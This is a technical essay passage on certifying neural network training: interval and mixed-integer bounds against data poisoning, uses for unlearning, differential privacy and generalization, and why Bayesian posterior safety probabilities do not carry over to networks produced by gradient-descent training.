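The resemblance to Bayesian verification reflects shared methods and authors. Sosnin and colleagues name the 2020 work on probabilistic safety among the closest earlier methods because it treated both inputs and weights as variables. Matthew Wicker is an author of both papers, and Marta Kwiatkowska, another author of the 2020 work, is also an author of FullCert and MIBP-Cert. The 2020 work bounded the forward pass but not the gradients. In 2022, Wicker and others bounded the gradients of interval-weight networks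 with respect to their inputs to certify explanations of a network's decisions. Abstract Gradient Training added bounds on gradients with respect to the weights, which made it possible to follow a whole training run.

### Poisoning, unlearning and privacy

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to make the trained model fail. The 2025 poisoning experiments used several data sets. For a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicted household electricity use, the bounds on the average error remained informative even when an attacker could slightly alter every example in a batch of 10,000.

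The largest image networks had most of their weights fixed. In one test, a small convolutional network had learned to tell normal from abnormal retinal scans, and fine-tuning on a rare disease changed only its last layer. Each batch had 6,000 scans, 3,000 of them from the new disease. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until an attacker could mislabel about 600 of those 3,000 scans. If the attacker could instead change pixels by more than 0.02 each, about 500 altered scans were enough to bring the certified accuracy below that level.

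On handwritten digits with flipped labels, deep partition aggregation gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training in every test. It trained 3,000 networks on separate parts of the data and combined their votes, so one altered example could change only one vote. This took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training trained a single network in a few seconds. Abstract Gradient Training first reduced each image to 32 numbers because its intervals are loose for problems with many classes.

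Machine unlearning deals with requests to delete people's data from a company's systems. If a certificate covers k removals, removing any k examples and retraining would give the same prediction, and Sosnin and colleagues suggest that the system could stay online until it has received k requests. But the guarantee holds only if retraining uses the same seed and the same batches, with gaps where the deleted examples were. Retraining in a new random order could change the prediction. The certificate also doesn't remove the deleted examples' influence from the existing weights.

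Differential privacy limits how much a model's answers can reveal about any single training example. For a privacy level ε, replacing one example may change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. A classifier with outputs 0 and 1 can achieve this by adding random noise to its output and reporting whether the result is above 0.5. Without a certificate, the noise has to be large enough to hide a change from 0 to 1. If a certificate shows that replacing up to k examples leaves the prediction unchanged, the noise can follow a Cauchy distribution with scale

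(6/ε) · e^(−εk/6)

For ε = 2, standard Laplace noise would change the answer 18% of the time, compared with 1.3% for Cauchy noise with a certificate for k = 15.

Sosnin and colleagues state that any upper bound on the theoretical noise level is valid, but the level used must also change gradually between neighbouring data sets. Otherwise the amount of noise reveals which one the model was trained on. Suppose one data set had a certificate for k = 15 and its neighbour had none, although both models predicted 1. The answer would be 0 with probability 1.3% for the first and 45% for the second, a factor of 35, while ε = 2 permits only 7.4. The interval method avoids this problem if it tries every k from 1 upwards, but skipping values could break the guarantee. Trying every k works because the box for k − 1 replacements in the neighbouring data set lies inside the box for k replacements in the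 original one.

In tests on synthetic clusters, retinal scans and film reviews, accuracy stayed close to its noise-free level at values of ε up to ten times smaller with certified noise than with standard noise. *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) continues this line of work.

### Why the intervals grow

A model with one weight shows what can go wrong. Its loss is (w² − 1)², which has two valleys, with minima at w = 1 and w = −1, and a hump between them at 0. The gradient is 4w³ − 4w, so a step with α = 0.05 changes w to

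w′ = 1.2w − 0.2w³

Suppose altered data in earlier batches could have left w anywhere in [0.5, 1.4], and the remaining batches are clean. The function on the right increases throughout this interval, so its endpoints map to the endpoints of the next interval. After one step, the true set is [0.575, 1.131], and further steps bring it closer to 1.

Naive interval arithmetic treats the two terms separately. It finds that 1.2w lies in [0.6, 1.68] and 0.2w³ in [0.025, 0.549], and subtracts:

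| Step | True set | Naive intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.5, 1.4] | [0.5, 1.4] |
| 1 | [0.575, 1.131] | [0.051, 1.655] |
| 2 | [0.652, 1.068] | [−0.845, 1.986] |
| 3 | [0.727, 1.038] | [−2.581, 2.504] |

After five steps, the naive interval is about 117 wide. Its upper end after the first step, 1.655, would require w to be 1.4 in one term and 0.5 in the other. From the second step on, the interval contains 0, so it no longer proves that training ends in the right-hand valley, although every real run ends there.

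The outcome is the same if the step is written differently, although the intervals change. Bounding the gradient in the form 4w(w² − 1) and then subtracting α times the result from w gives [0.231, 1.610], [−0.281, 1.915] and [−1.303, 2.298] as the first three intervals.

Lorenz and colleagues analysed this problem for FullCert, which also passes intervals through training. They identified two causes. Subtracting one interval from another adds their radii, so

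new radius = old radius + α · (radius of the gradient)

and the weight box can never shrink, even when training pulls all the real weight vectors together. Their second point concerns the optimum. While the whole interval lies on one side of it, the gradient can move both ends towards it. Once the interval contains the optimum, the gradient may have either sign, and the worst case pushes both ends outwards. Their analysis assumes a convex loss, which the example above does not have, but the same thing happens there because the interval contains the minimum at 1 from the start. They conclude that intervals work best with few training steps and small learning rates.

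FullCert covers an attacker who can slightly change every training example and the test input. Lorenz and colleagues tested it on Two-Moons, a data set of points on two interleaving half circles, and on images of handwritten ones and sevens. Each coordinate in Two-Moons could change by up to 0.001, and each pixel in the images by up to 0.0001. Training from scratch gave certified accuracies of 75% on Two-Moons and 60% on the digits. Starting from a network already trained on 100 clean examples raised both, because training then had to change the network less.

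The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. FullCert's software does not control rounding errors, which Lorenz and colleagues expect to be negligible in practice.

### Exact bounds, one step at a time

For every weight, MIBP-Cert solves two optimisation problems instead of using the naive subtraction. They find the smallest and largest values the weight can have after the next step. The constraints describe the whole step exactly, including the permitted changes to the data, the forward and backward passes, and the update. The old weight is the same variable wherever it appears, so in the one-weight example MIBP-Cert would return the true sets in the table.

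These problems are mixed-integer programs with products of unknowns, and each training step requires solving 2m of these programs for a network with m weights. In one test of the first two training steps, the solver explored 4 branches with batches of 10 examples and changes of up to 0.01, but 174,552 branches with batches of 100 and changes of up to 0.1.

Lorenz and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of MIBP-Cert with that of FullCert and, on Two-Moons, Abstract Gradient Training. Accuracies are in per cent, and ε is the largest permitted change to each feature.

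| Data | ε | FullCert | Abstract Gradient Training | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons | 0.0001 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| Two-Moons | 0.001 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Two-Moons | 0.01 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
| Iris flowers, two species | 0.1 | 88 | – | 100 |
| Iris flowers, two species | 0.3 | 20 | – | 40 |
| Breast cancer | 0.001 | 83 | – | 94 |
| Breast cancer | 0.01 | 38 | – | 51 |

The extra computation brings no benefit on Two-Moons when the changes are tiny, but it helps a good deal when they are larger.

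The constraints can also describe unintentional errors. In a health survey of 714 older adults, some people had left questions unanswered. MIBP-Cert allowed each missing answer in the training data to be any valid one, and proved that 95.8% of the test predictions would be the same whatever those answers were. When the constraints allowed for the possibility that people might have rated their mental health one level too high, the figure was 91.5%. The classifier was only 56.3% accurate, so many of these stable predictions were wrong.

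Lorenz and colleagues argue that exact steps keep the bounds stable when the loss is convex. This is not true in general, because MIBP-Cert puts a new box around the weights after every step, and the corners of that box may be unreachable. Take three weights with the convex loss

½(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²) + 0.9(w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃)

and let each start in [−1, 1]. With α = 0.1, the corner (1, −1, −1) moves to (1.08, −0.9, −0.9). This is closer to the optimum at zero, but the first weight has left the old box. By symmetry, every interval becomes [−1.08, 1.08], and the box keeps growing by 8% per step. After 50 steps it is about 47 times as wide as at the start, although every real run converges.

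The 2025 experiments show how much these repeated boxes can cost. Sosnin and colleagues trained a classifier with ten weights on 128 points and allowed one flipped label. They then added up the widths of the ten final intervals:

| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 339.7 | 2.2 s |
| Exact bounds, new box after every step | 198.5 | 290 s |
| Exact bounds for the whole run of 14 steps | 15.3 | 3,240 s |

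Computing each step exactly removed less than half of the interval width. Most of the improvement came from following the whole training run without enclosing the weights in a new box between steps. The last method's intervals were tight, since each endpoint was reached by some label flip. But the final box also contained some combinations of weights that no flip could produce, so a few predictions that no flip could change remained uncertified.

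Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, also removed this last box. They put the altered data, every training step and the final test into a single optimisation problem. Its solution is the worst possible attack, so the method is complete as well as sound. So far it works only for small linear models, and its guarantee still holds for only one random seed.

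### From reachable sets to generalization

In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker used these boxes to bound the generalization gap, the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. They started from an established idea called algorithmic stability. If replacing one training example never changes the loss on any example by more than s, the expected gap is at most s. This is because training examples and new examples come from the same distribution, so they are interchangeable before training.

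Let s(D) be the largest such change for the data set D. Abstract Gradient Training can bound s(D) for the data set at hand, but the expected gap is an average over all the data sets that could have been drawn, and some of them may be less stable. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore define

B(D) = max over D* of s(D*) · e^(−β d(D, D*))

where d(D, D*) is the number of examples in which the two data sets differ. Replacing one example changes B by at most a factor of e^β, so B is unlikely to be much lower for the observed data set than for a typical one. For n training examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

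expected gap ≤ B(D) · exp( β √(n ln(1/δ) / 2) + nβ²/8 )

With their default of β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is 3.85 for any n.

The bound on B uses a data set D* that differs from D in k examples. Replacing one more example gives a data set that differs from D in at most k + 1, so the weight box for k + 1 replacements contains the models trained on both data sets. If n = 500 and the loss can vary by at most 0.001 for each replaced example, then s(D*) is at most 0.001(k + 1) and the discount is e^(−0.0447k). Their product is largest at about 22 replacements, where it is 0.0086, and multiplying by 3.85 gives a bound of 0.033 on the expected gap. The bound therefore depends most on how stable training is when about √n examples change, not just one.

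The theorem requires independent examples from a single distribution, and a seed and β chosen without looking at the data. The loss need not be convex or smooth, but it must stay within finite limits even if every training example is replaced. The method proves this by computing a box for n replacements. Clipping the gradients makes such a box possible by limiting how far each weight can move from its starting value. In one experiment with κ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and 200 steps, that limit was 1.

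A box computed for many replacements is also valid for fewer, so a few boxes are enough for a sound bound. Computing 100 boxes for 500 examples and 100 training steps took 2.0 to 3.5 seconds.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested small networks on half-moons and on odd and even digits. They also trained small classifiers on features from larger networks with fixed weights, to tell animals from vehicles and to detect hate speech. They report that their bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other sound bounds. An earlier type of bound, which they estimated numerically, repeatedly fell below the true gap. Their own bounds loosened as they added layers.

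The main experiments used a version that averages the change in loss over new inputs, which requires 500 to 1,000 held-out examples. Let M be the width of the certified range of losses when every training example may change. With 500 held-out examples, 100 boxes and the default β, the statistical correction alone raises the bound on the gap to at least 0.15M. A much simpler test, which needs no boxes, is to run the trained network on 1,000 held-out examples. This gives a lower bound on its accuracy, 0.04 below the measured value, with 95% confidence. The other version needs no held-out data, but it has to cover the worst possible input, which in the half-moons test was far from any real data.

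The theorem also concerns the average gap over many possible data sets. For the gap of the one model that training produced, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker give a separate, considerably looser bound. With 500 examples and 95% confidence, this bound is at least 55 times the largest change in loss that replacing the entire training set could cause.

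## Why a posterior probability is not the probability that training succeeds

A bound on P_safe of, say, 0.95 invites an argument about training:

1. Weights drawn from q are safe with probability at least 0.95.
2. The distribution q matches the posterior.
3. Training draws its weights from the posterior.
4. So training produces a safe network with probability at least 0.95.

The box method proves the first statement. The next two are assumptions, and neither is true in general.

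The probabilities in the first and last statements also concern different random events. In the first, the data are fixed and someone draws a weight vector from q. In the last, the randomness comes from the seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Let r be the distribution of final weights over all seeds, for a given data set, architecture and training settings. The argument holds only if r gives the unsafe weights about as little probability as q does.

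### Does q match the posterior?

A Gaussian has one peak, while a network's posterior has very many, most of them duplicates. Swapping two hidden neurons together with all their weights leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 512 neurons gives every weight vector 512! equivalent copies. These copies are either all safe or all unsafe, so a Gaussian that covers only one of them still gives the right P_safe.

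The problem arises when peaks represent different functions. Suppose the posterior has two such peaks with equal probability, and that 99% of the weights in one are safe but only 20% in the other. P_safe is then 0.595 under the posterior, but 0.99 under a q that matches the first peak perfectly and omits the second. Variational inference barely penalises this omission. The divergence it minimises, KL(q ‖ posterior), is only ln 2, or about 0.69, and would be only about 4.6 even if the first peak held just 1% of the posterior.

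Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, measured how far common approximations are from long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) calls this the largest HMC experiment on Bayesian networks so far. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues used 512 specialised processors and as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data to obtain 720 weight vectors from three separate chains.

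The table compares each method's averaged predictions with those of HMC. Agreement is the share of test images for which both predict the same class. The difference is the total variation distance between their class probabilities, averaged over the images, and ranges from 0 to 1. The last two columns use test images corrupted in 16 ways.

| Method | Agreement (%) | Difference | Agreement, corrupted (%) | Difference, corrupted |
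|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0 | 0.074 | 86.0 | 0.133 |
| Best method based on noisy gradients | 92.7 | 0.099 | 80.9 | 0.194 |
| 50 separately trained networks | 91.5 | 0.115 | 79.3 | 0.220 |
| Gaussian with independent coordinates | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.5 | 0.245 |
| One ordinarily trained network | 85.5 | 0.190 | 72.0 | 0.334 |

The Gaussian with independent coordinates, which most of the certificates use, was further from HMC than 50 ordinary networks were. These figures probably understate the gap, because they compare averages at single images. P_safe depends on how individual networks behave over whole regions of inputs, and two distributions can have similar averages but very different shares of safe networks.

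HMC is also an imperfect reference. Izmailov and colleagues found that their chains largely agreed in their predictions but explored different parts of weight space. They also point out that no test can rule out that the chains missed a region holding most of the posterior.

A certificate based on Monte Carlo samples covers only the sampled networks. If 720 samples were independent draws from the posterior, the share of safe networks among them would be within about 0.05 of the true P_safe with 95% confidence. This calculation doesn't apply because successive HMC samples are correlated and the chains had not mixed fully.

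We also cannot assume that the error is always in the same direction. Variational inference gave higher bounds than HMC in the reach-avoid experiments, but Wicker and colleagues found the opposite for the averaged prediction in aircraft collision avoidance.

A better approximation of the posterior isn't necessarily safer. On the corrupted images, HMC had the lowest accuracy of the methods Izmailov and colleagues compared, at 70.9%. The Gaussian reached 75.4% and the 50 separately trained networks 77.0%.

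None of this affects a company that draws its networks from q, because the certificate is about q. The mismatch matters when someone uses q as a stand-in for something else, such as the result of ordinary training.

### The case for gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler

The idea that training samples from the posterior has a sound theoretical basis. Let U(w) = −log[p(w) p(D | w)], which is the height of the surface in the puck analogy for HMC. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent on U with Gaussian noise of a particular size:

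w ← w − η∇U(w) + √(2ηT) ε

Here η is the step size, ε is a standard Gaussian vector and T is called the temperature. With small steps, the distribution of w converges to one proportional to exp(−U(w)/T), which is the posterior if T = 1. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) uses this to argue that, after unlimited time, the probability that w is in a given valley of U is the posterior probability of that valley.

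Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is noisy too, because each step uses only a batch of examples. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, treat SGD with a constant learning rate as a random process that settles into a stationary distribution. They choose the learning rate and other settings to make this distribution as close as possible to the posterior.

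Suppose the average loss is quadratic around a minimum and, in one direction, has curvature a and gradient noise with variance v. With a small learning rate η, the SGD iterates eventually have variance ηv/(2a) in that direction. With n examples and a weak prior, the posterior variance is 1/(na). SGD matches the posterior variance if η = 2/(nv), but a single learning rate can do this in every direction only if v is the same in all of them.

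In practice, the noise is stronger in steeper directions. If the noise variance v is proportional to the curvature a, SGD spreads equally far in all directions, whereas the posterior is narrower in steep ones. For curvatures of 1 and 100, a learning rate that matches the posterior's spread in the flat direction makes SGD spread ten times as far as the posterior in the steep one.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported the best-known experimental evidence in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a million networks, each from a new random start, to tell odd digits from even ones, and stopped each run once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They recorded each network's labels for 100 test images and treated networks with identical labels as the same function. For comparison, they estimated each function's posterior probability with a Gaussian process,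 a model that describes infinitely wide networks.

There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label 100 images, but the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for other optimisers, architectures and data sets. They concluded that the architecture, not SGD, is the main reason networks generalise well.

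### The case against

Their results still allow a large error in a safety claim. The two probabilities of a function typically differed by a factor of less than ten. That is close agreement for probabilities that span 30 orders of magnitude, but a factor of ten is the difference between a 1% and a 10% chance of an unsafe network. Two networks that label 100 images identically can also respond differently to small changes in those images, which is what a robustness specification tests.

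The agreement also depended on the data. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the functions common to both samples still made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3% of SGD's. Training mostly found functions that never appeared in the posterior sample, and its average error was 13.4% instead of 5.8%.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the Gaussian process assumes infinite width and so doesn't describe practical networks. They instead drew random weights for a small convolutional network until they had 2,000 networks that correctly classified all 16 training images of zeros and sevens. This samples exactly from a posterior whose likelihood is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 otherwise. They also trained 2,000 networks with SGD on the same images.

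The random networks had an average test accuracy of 82.8%. SGD reached 83.6% when the starting weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. An earlier study had taken this similarity as evidence that the two methods behave alike. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

Rescaling the weights of a layer in these networks doesn't change which class they choose, so the posterior over classifiers is the same for all these starting distributions, but SGD's results differed. The posterior therefore can't determine what training produces, even for a tiny problem. Training did better than the posterior here, but it may not on another specification.

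Peleg and Hein found that widening a network improved accuracy under SGD but not under random sampling, and that deepening it reduced accuracy under both. The broader dispute continues, and *Deep lifts* (2026) cites evidence that the architecture explains much of what SGD learns, and also cases where gradient methods beat random sampling.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think that training real networks probably does not sample from the posterior. Langevin dynamics would in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. They also use noiseless gradient descent in a quadratic valley to show how the distribution of trained weights can differ from the posterior. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, then after time t the standard deviation in a direction with curvature a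 is e^(−at). For curvatures of 1 and 4, the standard deviations at t = 1 are 0.37 and 0.018. Their ratio is 20 and keeps growing with time, whereas in the posterior it is 2.

They find a weaker hypothesis more plausible, in which the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's probability under the distribution of starting weights. Their measurements are broadly consistent with it, since a network deliberately trained to generalize badly occupied a smaller region than a normal one. But this hypothesis wouldn't be enough to support the argument about safety, because it doesn't specify where in a region training ends, and one region can contain both safe and unsafe weights.

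Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, take a middle position. They note that the analysis by Mandt and colleagues requires the loss to be quadratic around a minimum, which fails for real networks because their loss is flat in many directions. They instead model SGD as diffusion through a porous material. In this model, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior (one raised to the power 1/T) and concentrates in the areas it can reach. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also derives a tempered posterior, assuming small steps, batches much smaller than the data set, and noise that changes slowly with the weights.

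Tempering alone can invalidate a guarantee. Suppose the posterior is Gaussian and a network is unsafe if one weight is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, which has probability 0.01. At temperature T = 2, the variance doubles and the probability of exceeding the same threshold rises to 0.05. At T = 4, it is 0.12.

### A loss with two valleys

The loss (w² − 1)² from the previous section has valleys at w = 1 and w = −1. Suppose a network is safe only if w is positive. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the posterior is symmetric too, so P_safe is exactly 0.5.

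With the same update as before, w′ = w(1.2 − 0.2w²), any w between 0 and 2.44 gives a positive result below 1.14, so a run that starts in this range stays positive and converges to 1. For the same posterior, the probability that training produces a safe network is therefore 1 if the weight starts at 0.5, 0 if it starts at −0.5, and about 0.84 if the starting weight is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5.

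Adding Langevin noise would eventually produce the posterior's even split, but the typical time to cross from one valley to the other grows roughly as e^B, where B is the height of the hump between them in U. If each of 100 examples contributes (w² − 1)² to U, then B is 100 and e^B is about 10⁴³.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes the same issue as two limits whose order can matter. If time goes to infinity first and the noise then goes to zero, the run's chance of being in each valley matches the posterior. If the noise goes to zero first, the run stays in the valley where it started. Ordinary training, with limited time and little noise, can be much closer to the second case.

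### What would carry the guarantee over

A guarantee for q does say something about training if r is provably close to q. Let u be the probability of unsafe weights under q, and s their probability under r. Sorting the weights into just two groups, safe and unsafe, can't increase the divergence between the distributions, so

KL(r ‖ q) ≥ s ln(s/u) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − u))

The terms s ln s + (1 − s) ln(1 − s) are together at least −ln 2, and −(1 − s) ln(1 − u) is never negative. This leaves KL(r ‖ q) ≥ s ln(1/u) − ln 2, and therefore

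s ≤ (KL(r ‖ q) + ln 2) / ln(1/u)

If 1% of q is unsafe and the divergence is 1, the bound is 1.69/4.61, or 0.37. Solving the first inequality exactly gives 0.36, and some distributions r reach that value, so no better bound is possible from the divergence alone. The table shows the simpler bound for other values:

| KL(r ‖ q) | u = 0.01 | u = 10⁻⁴ | u = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
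| 1 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 5 | none | 0.62 | 0.27 |

The guarantee weakens quickly because r can be concentrated where q has little probability. The certificates for image classifiers also allow u to be far above 0.01. The highest average in the corrected results of Batten and colleagues was 74%. With a lower bound of 0.74, u could be as high as 0.26, and a divergence of 1 would then allow up to 92% of training runs to produce an unsafe network.

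In a large network, the divergence is likely to be far above 1. Suppose q and r are both Gaussian with independent coordinates and the same mean, but r is ten times narrower. Each weight contributes ln 10 + 0.005 − 0.5, or about 1.81, to the divergence. For 1,000 weights the total is about 1,808, and the bound is useless unless u is below 10⁻⁷⁸⁵. This happens even though r lies well inside the region q covers and may be entirely safe.

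The divergence can also be infinite. With a fixed seed, r puts all its probability on a single point, to which a Gaussian q gives probability zero. Random seeds don't necessarily solve this. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) avoids SGD in its experiments because SGD may favour particular subregions of the weights that fit the data. If such a subregion had zero probability under the reference distribution, the divergence would be infinite.

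A bound on the ratio of the two densities would be more useful. If the density of r is at most M times that of q everywhere, then s is at most Mu. For example, if M = 10 and u = 0.01, s is at most 0.1. But nobody knows the density of r for a real network, and proving such a bound may be harder than proving safety directly.

Testing r itself is much easier. One can train networks with independent random seeds and run an ordinary verifier on each. If 299 in a row are safe, training produces a safe network with probability at least 0.99, at 95% confidence. This probability is the quantity in the fourth statement of the argument, and the test uses neither q nor the posterior. It does require training 299 networks, and someone who needs only one can just verify that one.

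### Proving that every outcome is safe

The other route doesn't use probability. If R is the reachable set of training and H is the maximal safe set, then

R ⊆ H

means that training cannot produce an unsafe network, whatever the distribution r looks like inside R. The posterior plays no part in this.

In the two-valley example, if altered batches leave w in [0.5, 1.4], every later value is positive, so R lies inside the safe set and training always succeeds, although P_safe is only 0.5. Conversely, if 99% of the posterior is safe but every run starts in a valley that belongs to the other 1%, training always fails, although P_safe is 0.99.

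Sosnin and colleagues note that the proofs for Bayesian networks do not extend directly to training, so these proofs don't provide R. But once another method has enclosed R in a box, bound propagation can check that box without comparing it with any boxes found earlier for q.

The proof can fail even if R is safe, because the enclosing box may be much larger than R. This happens with naive intervals in the two-valley example. Projecting each update into a certified region avoids this problem but changes what the network learns.

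Most certificates of this kind also hold for only one seed, but one could combine the proof with sampling to make a claim about new seeds. If R lies inside H for each of 299 independently chosen seeds, we can be 95% confident that the same is true of a new seed with probability at least 0.99. Training from any seed for which R lies inside H produces a safe network under every permitted alteration of the data.

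### What the probability means in use

If a company draws its weights from q, the meaning of P_safe = p (for example, p = 0.95) depends on how often it draws them.

If the company draws one network and keeps it, there is a 5% chance that the product will have a failing input in T for as long as it is in use. Copying that network to 10,000 devices doesn't spread the risk, because either all the devices have the flaw or none do. If each device gets its own draw, about 500 of them will have a flaw, though not necessarily the same one.

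If the company draws a new network for every query, it will eventually draw an unsafe one. The probability that 20 independent draws are all safe is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, and for 100 draws it is 0.006. To have a 95% chance that all 20 are safe, p would have to be 0.9974. Pointwise safety usually suits this case better, because an unsafe network doesn't fail on every input.

A company that installs the mean of q does not sample from q, so p does not apply to its network. Suppose a network is unsafe only if one particular weight is within 0.01 standard deviations of its mean. Then P_safe is 0.992, but the network at the mean is unsafe. Nor does p apply to the weights from an ordinary training run. They are one particular vector, and as *You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes, not necessarily one that is highly probable under the posterior.

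If P_safe averages 0.74 over a set of test images, a network drawn from the posterior is safe on 74% of the images on average. This doesn't mean that 74% of networks are safe on all of them. With 100 specifications that each have P_safe = 0.99, the probability that a network meets all of them could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99, depending on how much the sets of failing networks overlap.

### What the specification leaves out

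All these methods prove that outputs stay in S for inputs in T, but people have to choose both sets, and the proof cannot show that they chose badly. This is true of P_safe, guarantees for the averaged prediction, safe update regions and reachable sets.

The choice of S can make a certificate weaker than it appears. In their 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues defined S around the Bayesian network's own prediction for the unchanged input. If that prediction is wrong, a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout T counts as safe. Defining S around the true label avoids this problem, but the certificate then depends on the quality of the labels.

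T is usually a small box around a known input, and many changes that matter in practice lie outside it. In the study by Izmailov and colleagues, corrupting the photographs reduced the accuracy of HMC's averaged predictions from 89.6% to 70.9%. A certificate for tiny changes to each pixel would not have covered most of the corrupted photographs.

A backdoor attack can exploit the same gap. The attacker alters the training data so that the network behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in the input. Sosnin and colleagues cite a lane-detection system with a backdoor that a traffic cone could trigger. If every T is a small box around a picture without a cone, every weight vector with the backdoor could satisfy every specification. P_safe could then be 1, and the reachable set could lie entirely inside H, even though the system would still detect lanes incorrectly whenever a cone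 appeared.
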